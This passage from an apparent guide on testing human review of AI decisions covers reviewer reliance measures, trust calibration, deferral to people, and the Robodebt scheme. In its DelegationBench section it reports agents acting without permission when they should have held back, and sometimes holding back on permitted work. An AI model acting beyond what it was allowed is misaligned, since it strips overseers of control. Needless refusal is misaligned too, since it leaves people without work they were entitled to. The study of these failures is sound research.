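A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer is equally likely to switch whether the system is right or wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting its answer.

| Measure | Reviewer who scored 865 | Reviewer who scored 835 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance, *s* | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Relative AI reliance, *r* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loss from mis-reliance | 5 cases | 25 cases |
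| Loss from failing to tell cases apart | 80 cases | 90 cases |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.78 | 0 |
| Leaning, *c* | −0.14 | −0.52 |

If the better reviewer kept the same sensitivity but leaned towards accepting by the ideal amount, they would gain fewer than three cases. They need help spotting errors much more than advice on how much to trust the system. The formulas assume that a reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal spread. They also break down in small samples, because *z* becomes infinite if a reviewer catches every error.

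The buyer can also ask reviewers how often they think the system is right, and subtract its actual accuracy from their answer. It is better to do this separately for each kind of case, because errors can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose the system is right on 95 per cent of 800 typed claims and 45 per cent of 200 handwritten ones, or 85 per cent of all claims. A reviewer who thinks it is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds has an overall error of zero, but overestimates its accuracy on handwritten claims by 40 percentage points. Even a reviewer who knows how often the system fails on handwritten claims may be unable to spot the failures.

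### Why a trust score is not enough

Questionnaires cost less than these tests, but they measure how much people say they trust a system, not how much they rely on it. A more elaborate trust score has problems too. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's trust during use, mainly from whether they accept each answer and partly from their ratings. It then subtracts an estimate of how trustworthy the machine is. If the gap exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.06 for legal tasks to 0.08 for hiring, the chatbot records over-trust or under-trust and shows a warning.

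Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 logged steps. A hidden observer sometimes introduced flaws into its answers, but the estimate of the user's trust did not change in 16 of 25 such events. The chatbot's warnings also had little visible effect. When it showed an over-trust warning and no other intervention, the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

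The machine's estimate began at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, so the chatbot classed every participant as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. Later changes to the estimate depended on how serious the observer thought each flaw was, not on a measured error rate. Ding and colleagues recognise the problem and conclude that the comparison should use the evidence, not two numbers derived from it. In an acceptance test, that evidence is the record of what the reviewer and the system answered and which of them was right.

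Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure only behaviour. Their trust calibration distance is

*T* = |*G* − *g*|

where *G* is the total reward from the best possible decisions and *g* is the reward the team actually earned. With one point for each right answer, and a right answer available in every case, the two reviewers in the table have distances of 135 and 165. Both figures include the 50 cases that the person and the system both got wrong, although choosing between their answers could not have fixed those. The distance also falls when the software improves, even if the reviewer's judgement does not. Someone who follows a system blindly has a distance of 150 per 1,000 cases if it is 85 per cent accurate, and 50 if it is 95 per cent accurate. This makes it hard to accept the description by Henrique and Santos of the distance as independent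 of each team member's performance.

They also use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice works best in different circumstances, to indicate whose opinion to trust in each case. On three existing datasets, its choices earned 10 to 38 per cent more reward than the original decisions. But nobody saw the indicator while making decisions, so a buyer cannot tell from this result whether staff would follow it.

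### Designing the acceptance test

The buyer should define what counts as a right answer and set the pass mark before it sees any results, preferably in the tender. It should also specify the oversight policy being tested, because reviewers who see every claim may behave differently from those who see only the doubtful ones.

The participants should be a random selection of the people who will do the work, including new and part-time staff, rather than volunteers, who may be keener on the system than their colleagues. They should all get the training that the buyer plans to give in practice, if possible a few days before the test.

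The buyer can start with a random sample of recent cases, which the vendor should not see in advance. Each case needs a known answer. Where the outcome never comes to light, as with applicants whom a lender refused, a panel of experienced staff can agree on an answer without seeing what the system or the reviewers decided. If the panel cannot agree on some cases, the buyer should report how many it left out, because dropping the hardest cases makes both the system and the reviewers look more accurate than they are.

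The buyer can then run the system on the whole pool, which costs little, and find out where it goes wrong. The test must include enough of these errors to show whether reviewers catch them. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Reviewers can know that the system makes mistakes, as they would at work, but they should not know how many are in the test.

In the session, the reviewer reads the file, gives an answer, sees the system's output on the real screen and answers again. They should have the same time per case as in daily work, including any time needed to write reasons for an override. The buyer records both answers and the time taken.

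Asking reviewers for a first answer makes them think before they see the output, which their daily work may not require. If caseworkers will normally see the system's score as soon as they open a file, a second group should take the test with the score visible from the start. The buyer cannot calculate *s* and *r* for this group, because its members give no first answers, but can compare how well the two groups do on their final answers. If the group that answered first does much better, the buyer might make the first answer part of the job.

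Finally, the buyer adjusts the results to the normal mix of cases, since the test may contain more system errors than daily work does. The buyer compares the pair's score with those of the system alone and the staff alone, separately for important groups of claimants or kinds of case, because a good average can hide many wrong refusals in one group. The result applies to the version of the system tested.

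### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the buyer wants to estimate *s* to within 0.10 either way, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula for a proportion, with the most cautious assumption that *s* is 0.5, gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96

These must be cases where the person is right and the system is wrong. Such cases make up 100 of the 1,000 in the example, so the buyer needs about 960 cases in all. Those 960 would include 144 where only the system is right, which is enough to estimate *r* to within about 0.08.

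Choosing test cases by whether the system gets them right reduces the number needed from 960 to 688. In the example, the system gets 150 cases wrong, and the person is right on 100 of these. A test with 144 known system errors should therefore include about 96 of the cases that matter for *s*. For *r*, the buyer needs 544 cases that the system gets right, because the person initially gets 96 of them wrong.

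These figures treat every answer as independent, but some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer contributes *m* of the relevant cases, the buyer must multiply the sample by roughly

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike one reviewer's results are. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1 and eight reviewers each see 12 cases on which only they are right. Those 96 cases then contain about as much information as 46 independent ones. Adding more cases for the same eight people would never be enough, because the effective number cannot rise above 80 (8 ÷ 0.1). With 24 reviewers who each read a different set of 60 cases, the buyer would get 144 relevant cases, worth 96 independent ones. That makes 1,440 readings.

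Showing that the person and system together beat the system alone takes far more cases than showing that they beat the person alone. In a test of 1,000 cases, the better reviewer in the example makes 60 right overrides and 45 wrong ones, and so gets 15 more cases right than the system alone. The 95 per cent margin around that gain is about 20 cases either way, so the pair might really be slightly worse than the system. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the buyer would need about 3,650 cases, even if every answer were independent. The gain over the caseworker alone is 65 cases, give or take 23, which 1,000 cases show clearly. A test large enough for a vendor to show that its product helps staff may therefore be too small for the buyer to show that staff improve on the product's results.

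### READY and the price of reliability

In *READY or Not*, researchers at the company Scale AI and two universities present Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a method for part of this problem (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026). The user first defines what counts as a successful piece of work. A search on one set of cases then finds the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a chosen level of reliability. The user then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases that were not used in the search.

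Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit, for example, asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes or no, or finds that the record lacks data or is medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician, and the organisation accepts the rest without review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

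*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those, and *h* is the clinicians' accuracy on the rest.

They used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. To pass, a policy had to reach 76 per cent reliability even at the bottom of its statistical margin of error. When choosing a threshold, they aimed five points above the target in case the threshold suited the first half by luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95 per cent of policies passed with this allowance and only 46 per cent without it. A buyer who chooses a threshold and tests it on the same cases should therefore not rely much on the result.

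GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the first half of the cases, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to meet the target, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers in the second half and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so a less strict threshold was enough.

These percentages depend partly on which thresholds were available. A system that reports only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds, so its estimated reliability may land well above the target. Both policies overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 85.6 per cent for Sonnet 5. However, the difference between the two systems does not seem to be due to the thresholds. Reaching an estimated 80 per cent on the held-out cases required reviewing at least 29.3 per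 cent of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 12.0 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

The assumption about the clinicians is more serious. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would be right on 90 per cent of the cases they received, and no clinician reviewed any of the answers. They do report what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Share of GPT-5.4's answers to review | Share of Sonnet 5's answers to review |
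|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems are nearly equal with perfect reviewers, but 27 points apart with reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time. Which product is better, and by how much, therefore depends on how accurate the buyer's staff are. Real reviewers may well be right less than 90 per cent of the time, since they would receive the cases the agent is least sure about, which are probably harder than average. They might also see the agent's wrong answer before forming their own.

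Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy each policy needs to pass, which is 80.5 per cent for the GPT-5.4 policy and 67.7 per cent for the Sonnet 5 policy. A hospital could give its own clinicians a sample of the low-confidence cases and see whether they reach the relevant figure.

The organisation should also ask whether saving clinicians' time is worth the loss of accuracy under these policies. If clinicians really were right on 90 per cent of cases, sending them every case would give better results than either policy. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed more than 90 per cent of its cases reviewed, so clinicians would save little time.

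Scale AI sells data, evaluation and AI applications to businesses, so it benefits commercially if buyers conclude that they need more than a public benchmark. Chatrath and colleagues describe their testbed as open and publish detailed results, which makes their claims easier to check. They write that neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 5 remained deployable when serious faults in an agent's procedure also counted as failures, but their table shows both passing, with review rates of 46.9 and 41.6 per cent respectively.

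### Objections to joint testing

This testing takes a lot of staff time. At 12 minutes per case, 1,440 readings take 288 hours, or about 41 seven-hour working days, not counting preparation. That seems worthwhile for a department that decides 100,000 claims a year, because the difference between the two reviewers in the example, 30 cases in 1,000, would amount to 3,000 extra wrong decisions a year. A charity buying a tool to sort a few hundred grant applications could not justify the expense. It could join other buyers in a shared test, or borrow the medical-device approach and watch 15 people work through a few cases that the tool is known to get wrong. If most of them accept an obviously wrong score, the charity has enough evidence to ask for a different screen.

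People may look more vigilant in a test than they will be at work, because they know that someone is watching, they expect errors, and they haven't yet had months of correct output to make them complacent. But they are also new to the system and may improve with practice, so the test could overstate or understate how well they will do later. Airport security software partly addresses this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could similarly put old claims with known errors into the normal queue, as long as staff know about the practice and no payment depends on the answer. This would bring the test closer to daily work, although it could not show how the same people will perform after a year.

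Ferrario and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that complementarity, where a person and a system do better together than either does alone, is a poor yardstick for four reasons. First, it lacks a clear theory of how people and systems produce the gain. Second, it can be measured only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a reviewer decide the case in front of them. Third, it is relative to how well each performs alone, so a person and a system who are each right 55 per cent of the time would pass by reaching 60 per cent together, while a perfect system would fail because nobody could improve on it. Fourth, it ignores both the size of the gain and what it takes to achieve it. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

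The complaint about cost leads them to a formula that a buyer can use:

net gain = (lower of the two error rates − the pair's error rate) − *λ* × cost

Here *λ* is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. In the thousand-case example, the system's error rate is 15 per cent and the better pair's is 13.5 per cent, a difference of 15 errors. At 12 minutes per case, review would take 200 hours, or more than 13 hours for each error it prevents. That may be worthwhile to prevent a missed tumour but not a misfiled invoice.

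Supporters of joint testing can accept most of this criticism, because a test need not require complementarity. A buyer can set a minimum accuracy, with separate limits for the most harmful errors and for important groups, and then use the net gain to decide how much review to pay for. An acceptance test is also one of the few occasions when the right answers are available. The complaint about individual cases still holds, and a test doesn't settle what to do if the pair meets the minimum but the system alone meets it more cheaply.

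## The case for letting the system decide alone where human review adds errors

If the system alone meets the buyer's minimum and costs less than the system and reviewer together, the buyer could stop the review. Review is hardest to justify when the reviewer cannot tell the system's errors from its successes. This was true of the reviewer who scored 835 in the thousand-case example, whose review took 200 hours and left the department with 15 more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

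People who hold this view can accept that the system is worse than a person at some cases. They would assign each case to one or the other, then audit the outcomes. Suppose again that the system is right on 95 per cent of 800 typed claims and 45 per cent of 200 handwritten ones, and that the caseworker is right on 80 per cent of both. If the system decides the typed claims and the caseworker decides the handwritten ones, they get 760 + 160 = 920 right. That is 55 more than the better reviewer got right by checking everything, and it takes 40 hours instead of 200.

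### A radiology experiment from 2022

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for splitting cases this way. Although the paper is dated 2026, one of its two registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), gives trial dates from January to May 2022, and Agarwal and colleagues published a first version in July 2023.

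The researchers had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients under all four arrangements, at least two weeks apart. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

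The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' readings in the best way would have raised this to 0.88. But radiologists who saw the predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer, yet did no better on average. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 per cent.

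The flat average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. That alone would have made the AI less useful but not harmful. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not have fixed this. When the AI's predicted chance of a condition was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists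 who saw it raised their estimates on average when they should have lowered them.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, counting $10 for a radiologist's time and nothing for the AI's. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in only about 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate split made fewer costly errors than radiologists reading every case unaided, and it saved $4.90 per case.

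The saving may be smaller in a hospital. The calculation treats each condition separately, but a radiologist who has to open an X-ray to look for one condition saves little time if the AI decides about another. The experiment also didn't test whether longer training or experience would correct the radiologists' mistakes. A current system that could read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage, but they might also respond to it differently.

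Newer work doesn't settle whether the result holds for current systems. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests a new assignment rule on probabilities from radiologists and AI for the same two conditions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. For abnormalities around the heart, when radiologists' time was free, the rule involved them in 78.5 per cent of cases and scored 0.768. When their time was expensive, it involved none of them and scored the same. For airspace opacity, it kept radiologists involved when their time had a moderate cost.

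Evidence from live use is harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists using an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, agreed with 97 per cent of its negative findings and 84 per cent of its positive ones. They didn't accept everything, but agreement rates don't show who was right, and the study has yet to estimate the AI's effect on patients. Other evidence favours human review. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists did better with a model's support and that the model did better with theirs. A buyer therefore can't assume that review adds errors, and needs its own test to find out where it does.

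### How delegation works

The simplest way to divide the work is a confidence threshold like the ones in READY, below which cases go to a person.

An organisation can set the confidence threshold below which a system passes cases to a person by comparing the cost of abstaining with the expected cost of an error. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) notes that declining to answer carries a specified cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 and a caseworker's time costs $10 per case. If the caseworker is always right, the system should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 10 per cent, so the threshold is 90 per cent confidence. If the caseworker gets 20 per cent of these cases wrong, passing one on costs $10 + 0.2 × $100 = $30 on average, and the threshold falls to 70 per cent. The system should therefore decide more cases itself when reviewers make more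 errors.

A single threshold treats the caseworker as equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption by adding a second model, which researchers call the rejector, to decide who handles each case:

1. The buyer or vendor collects past cases with the right answers and the answers that people gave.
2. The rejector learns to estimate how likely a person is to be right on a case with given features.
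3. For each new case *x*, the rejector compares that estimate with the system's confidence. The case goes to a person if

P(person is right | *x*) > P(system is right | *x*).

The first step can be expensive because people must decide many cases that the system may later handle alone. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats these human decisions as a cost the developer must budget for.

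Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested the method on a public dataset of 324 chest X-rays read by radiologists with and without AI help. Across judgements about 14 conditions, the AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, radiologists alone 91.9 per cent, and radiologists with AI help 92.3 per cent. Standard learning to defer, which sends each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0 per cent. When the system could also send cases to a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, and people handled 38 per cent of the cases.

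This fits poorly with the advice to keep people and AI apart, since the gain appeared only when the rejector could combine them. But Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists, and no single radiologist on a night shift can match that pooled reading. One of their best rejectors also used only the name of the condition, so it amounts to a 14-row table of who should look for each condition. A hospital could write such a table from its own test results.

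### What the rejector cannot see

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) shows that delegation shifts a difficult problem to the rejector, the component that chooses whether the person or the system answers each case. The paper calls a predictor calibrated for a grouping of cases if, within each group, its probabilities match how often each answer is right. A predictor with a finer grouping distinguishes more kinds of case. Delegation passes on the chosen answer unchanged, so the person and the system stay as well calibrated as they were. But the rejector must group cases finely enough to separate those where the person is more likely to be right from those where the system is.

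The more detailed the person's expertise, the more finely the rejector must group cases. At the extreme, the rejector would contain so much of the person's knowledge that the buyer might not need the person.

The problem gets worse when the person uses information that the rejector lacks. Suppose 100 claims show the same two-month gap in income, and 20 of the files contain a hospital letter that explains the gap but was never entered as data. The system gets those 20 wrong and 76 of the other 80 right. The caseworker gets all 20 right, but only 52 of the others. Without data from the letters, the rejector compares 76 right answers with 72 and leaves every claim to the system. With that data, it would send the 20 to the caseworker, and 96 claims would be decided correctly. More training cases of the same kind would not help, because the 100 claims look alike in the data.

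Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that when people know a lot that the system doesn't, it is more natural to combine the two answers than to choose between them. But combining requires a person to look at every case, which removes the saving from letting the system decide some cases alone. Where possible, recording the missing fact takes less work. A clerk can tick a box for "medical letter in file", which supplies that fact to the rejector, without having to decide the claim.

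The result is a mathematical proof about the best possible rejector, and the researchers did not test their delegation results on real people's decisions. It doesn't show that an imperfect rejector is worse than having people review everything. In the example, the system still beats the caseworker by four claims. A supporter of delegation can accept the theorem and ask how much the hidden information helps. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history cut radiologists' errors by only 4 per cent. It may help far more in welfare work, where a single letter can determine the outcome of a claim.

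### Agents that must decide when to ask

An agent often has to make the rejector's choice itself. The accounts agent from the first section, for example, must decide whether to pay an unusual invoice or ask the clerk. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this judgement with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives the model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

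Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two agreed on 149 of them. Ten models then judged each scenario five times. A model asks too little if it acts where most of the students would not, and is too cautious if it holds back where most of them would act.

| Model | Acted when it should have held back | Held back when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
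| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they asked too little than in how often they were too cautious. The three students are a small, unrepresentative group and all agreed on only 79 scenarios, so the percentages are not strictly error rates.

A good agreement score can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo a deletion.

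The most important finding for buyers is that every model asked less often when it did the task with software tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a buyer who tests an agent with a questionnaire may expect many more questions than its staff will receive.

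Written rules helped a great deal. Three of the models applied them with 97.3 to 100 per cent accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. The accounts department should therefore specify which payments need approval, such as any to a new supplier or above a fixed amount, rather than leave the agent to judge what counts as unusual. It can then check in a working copy of its payment software that the agent stops for approval.

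### Accountability, rare cases and the law

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a paper on the theory of deferral, names unclear accountability as a risk when a model and a person share decisions. A supporter of letting the system decide alone can argue that delegation makes accountability clearer, because each case has one decision-maker. If the system wrongly refuses a typed claim, the manager who approved the rule for typed claims is responsible, and nobody blames a caseworker who had four minutes to notice the error.

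This reply works better for the department than for the claimant. The manager can defend the rule and its error rate, but never considered this particular claim. Letting claimants appeal to a person would partly address this. The buyer can also keep the most serious decisions for people, whatever the system's confidence. That would fit *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), in which participants often described AI doing much of a task while people kept authority at important points.

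Rare cases are a stronger objection. A system may be confidently wrong about a kind of claim for which it has little data, and the rejector will have too few examples to detect the error. Even Agarwal and colleagues had too few X-rays with AI predictions above 80 per cent to say reliably whether people or the AI did better on them. Supporters can answer that a hurried reviewer may miss the same errors, and that the buyer can send unfamiliar kinds of case to people by default. That default works only for kinds the buyer can describe in advance, such as claims under a new law. The buyer still needs to sample the system's decisions to catch errors in kinds of case that nobody anticipated.

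The law sometimes forbids delegation, as Canada's directive does at its two highest impact levels. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when the person affected has given explicit consent. A supporter would delegate where these rules allow it, and argue for changing a rule where tests show that mandatory review produces more wrong refusals. Until the rule changes, the buyer has to provide a real human decision. The radiology results suggest that one way is to have the reviewer decide without seeing the system's answer.

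### What the buyer must still require

A buyer who removes the human reviewer also removes the person most likely to notice when something goes wrong, so the contract and budget must provide for another way to detect problems.

The buyer should run regular outcome audits, which compare the system's decisions with what turned out to be right, separately for each kind of case and each important group. Ordinary records rarely show whether a refusal was right, so the buyer can give a random sample of refusals to a panel like the one in the acceptance test.

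A random share of the cases that the system would decide alone should also go to a caseworker who cannot see its answer. This shows whether people have become better than the system at some kind of case, gives the rejector fresh examples, and keeps staff in practice. The panel should settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements, since the system and the caseworker may both be wrong.

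Suppose a department decides 80,000 typed claims a year and caseworkers review a sample of 2 per cent. Reviewing those 1,600 claims would take them 320 hours, compared with 16,000 hours for all the claims. If the system's error rate is 5 per cent, a year's sample measures it to within about 1.1 percentage points. A quarter's sample measures it only to within 2.1 points, so the department could easily miss a rise to 7 per cent for several months. It should take a larger sample after each update, and a larger sample of any kind of claim that is rare or especially harmful to get wrong.

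*A way to switch back.* The buyer should decide in advance what error rate will return a kind of case to people, and the contract should let it change the threshold or turn off automatic decisions without the vendor's consent. The buyer also needs enough staff to handle the returned cases. If each caseworker handles 35 claims a day, 80,000 typed claims would occupy about ten full-time caseworkers, while the 20,000 handwritten ones need fewer than three. A department that has kept only those three would have too few people to take the typed claims back. It could instead return to an earlier version of the system, hold refusals until someone has read them, or share trained staff with another office, but it has to arrange this before it lets the other caseworkers go.

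## The case for making the institution justify the purchase and answer for its decisions

Managers, not caseworkers, choose the system, the time allowed for each claim and the number of colleagues who could take the work back. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules should therefore target the institution that decides to use an algorithm, and should apply before it starts using it. Most current rules rely instead on the person who checks the output.

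### Green's survey and his two objections

Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and similar papers on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that an official must be free to depart from the system's output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest that this comes from a reviewer who can override the system, understands how it works and weighs other relevant information, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

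Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving people real discretion can make decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. On policies that require meaningful human input, Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust incorrect output more.

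The second objection, which follows from the first, is that an agency may adopt a system it should have rejected if it can answer every doubt by pointing to the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it must be good enough to do so.

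The reviewer can also take blame that belongs to the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators, although he doesn't excuse the investigators entirely.

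In these cases, institutions used the reviewer as a defence. Green did not compare agencies that have oversight rules with agencies that lack them, so the cases don't show how often such rules lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have turned down.

### Justification, approval and the option not to buy

Green proposes two stages for high-stakes uses. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. The agency first considers whether the use is one that no level of accuracy could make acceptable, as Green believes is true of facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it assesses how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well rigorous, transparent tests support using the algorithm for that task.

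| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Green therefore agrees with supporters of delegation about one of the four boxes. In the two mixed boxes, people would decide alone unless the agency can show that the algorithm improves their decisions. He suggests testing this first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how it will track overrides afterwards. Without good evidence that the proposed oversight works, it should not combine the algorithm with human decisions.

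Deciding not to buy is thus an ordinary result of the process, and the organisation can still improve things in other ways. A benefits office that wants fewer overpayments could simplify its income form and see how many errors disappear. It should consider this while it defines the need, because by the time it issues a tender for scoring software, it has already chosen scoring as the solution.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a published report and a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how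 the final version responds to them.

US federal agencies already have to do much of the first stage. Under M-25-21, OMB requires the impact assessment to compare the expected benefit with existing processes and to cover the effects of not using AI, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum has no equivalent of the second stage, since it recommends hearings and other consultation but doesn't let the public refuse approval.

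### Does the argument hold?

A critic could say that Green's evidence shows that oversight has been badly designed, not that it is useless. Green himself calls it an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and studies in which people did better when they gave an answer before seeing the algorithm's. It is also hard to tell when a judge's override is a mistake, because a judge who detains someone despite a score that favours release may be considering something the score leaves out. This would not excuse harsher treatment of Black defendants.

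Green has two replies. The first is that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so the staff are poorly placed to find its mistakes, though less so when they have facts it lacks. The second is that when an algorithm is put to an unjust use, even perfect reviewers would only make that use more accurate. On the whole, the evidence supports making the agency prove that its reviewers catch errors. It doesn't support assuming that they never will, and well-designed review could pass Green's own test.

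Public approval is the harder part to carry out. A city council can debate a few surveillance cameras, but not every update to every product. It could instead approve a use within stated limits and review it again only after a change that makes the earlier evidence misleading, which is roughly OMB's definition of a significant modification. Timing would also need care. The Federation of American Scientists found that US agencies and vendors already struggle to tell when in a purchase to do risk assessments. A private lender has no electorate. Its board could sign the same kind of justification, but it answers to shareholders, not to rejected applicants.

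Approval also depends on what the approvers know and whom they care about. Both were problems in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which elected ministers had approved.

### Robodebt

The Department of Human Services devised Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme began in 2015. According to the Law Society Journal (LSJ), the department took each person's annual income figure from the tax office, averaged it over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person received a letter and might then face a debt.

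Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. The tax data and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the money evenly over the year, which is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work.

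Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people.

Several groups objected. Recipients could dispute a debt, but the burden of proof had moved to them, and they might need payslips from five years earlier. Peter Whiteford, a welfare policy researcher, told ANU Reporter that he had warned in 2017 about income averaging (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against debts calculated by averaging.

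Carney's rulings should have been the most effective objection, but the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, as Justice Kyrou explained in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department neither appealed nor accepted the reasoning, and kept averaging. A recipient who won could escape a debt, but others in the same position never learnt that the tribunal had rejected the method.

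The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported from the later inquiry that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. She said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about workload is fair, but the department still needed a way to pick out the few decisions that affected everybody.

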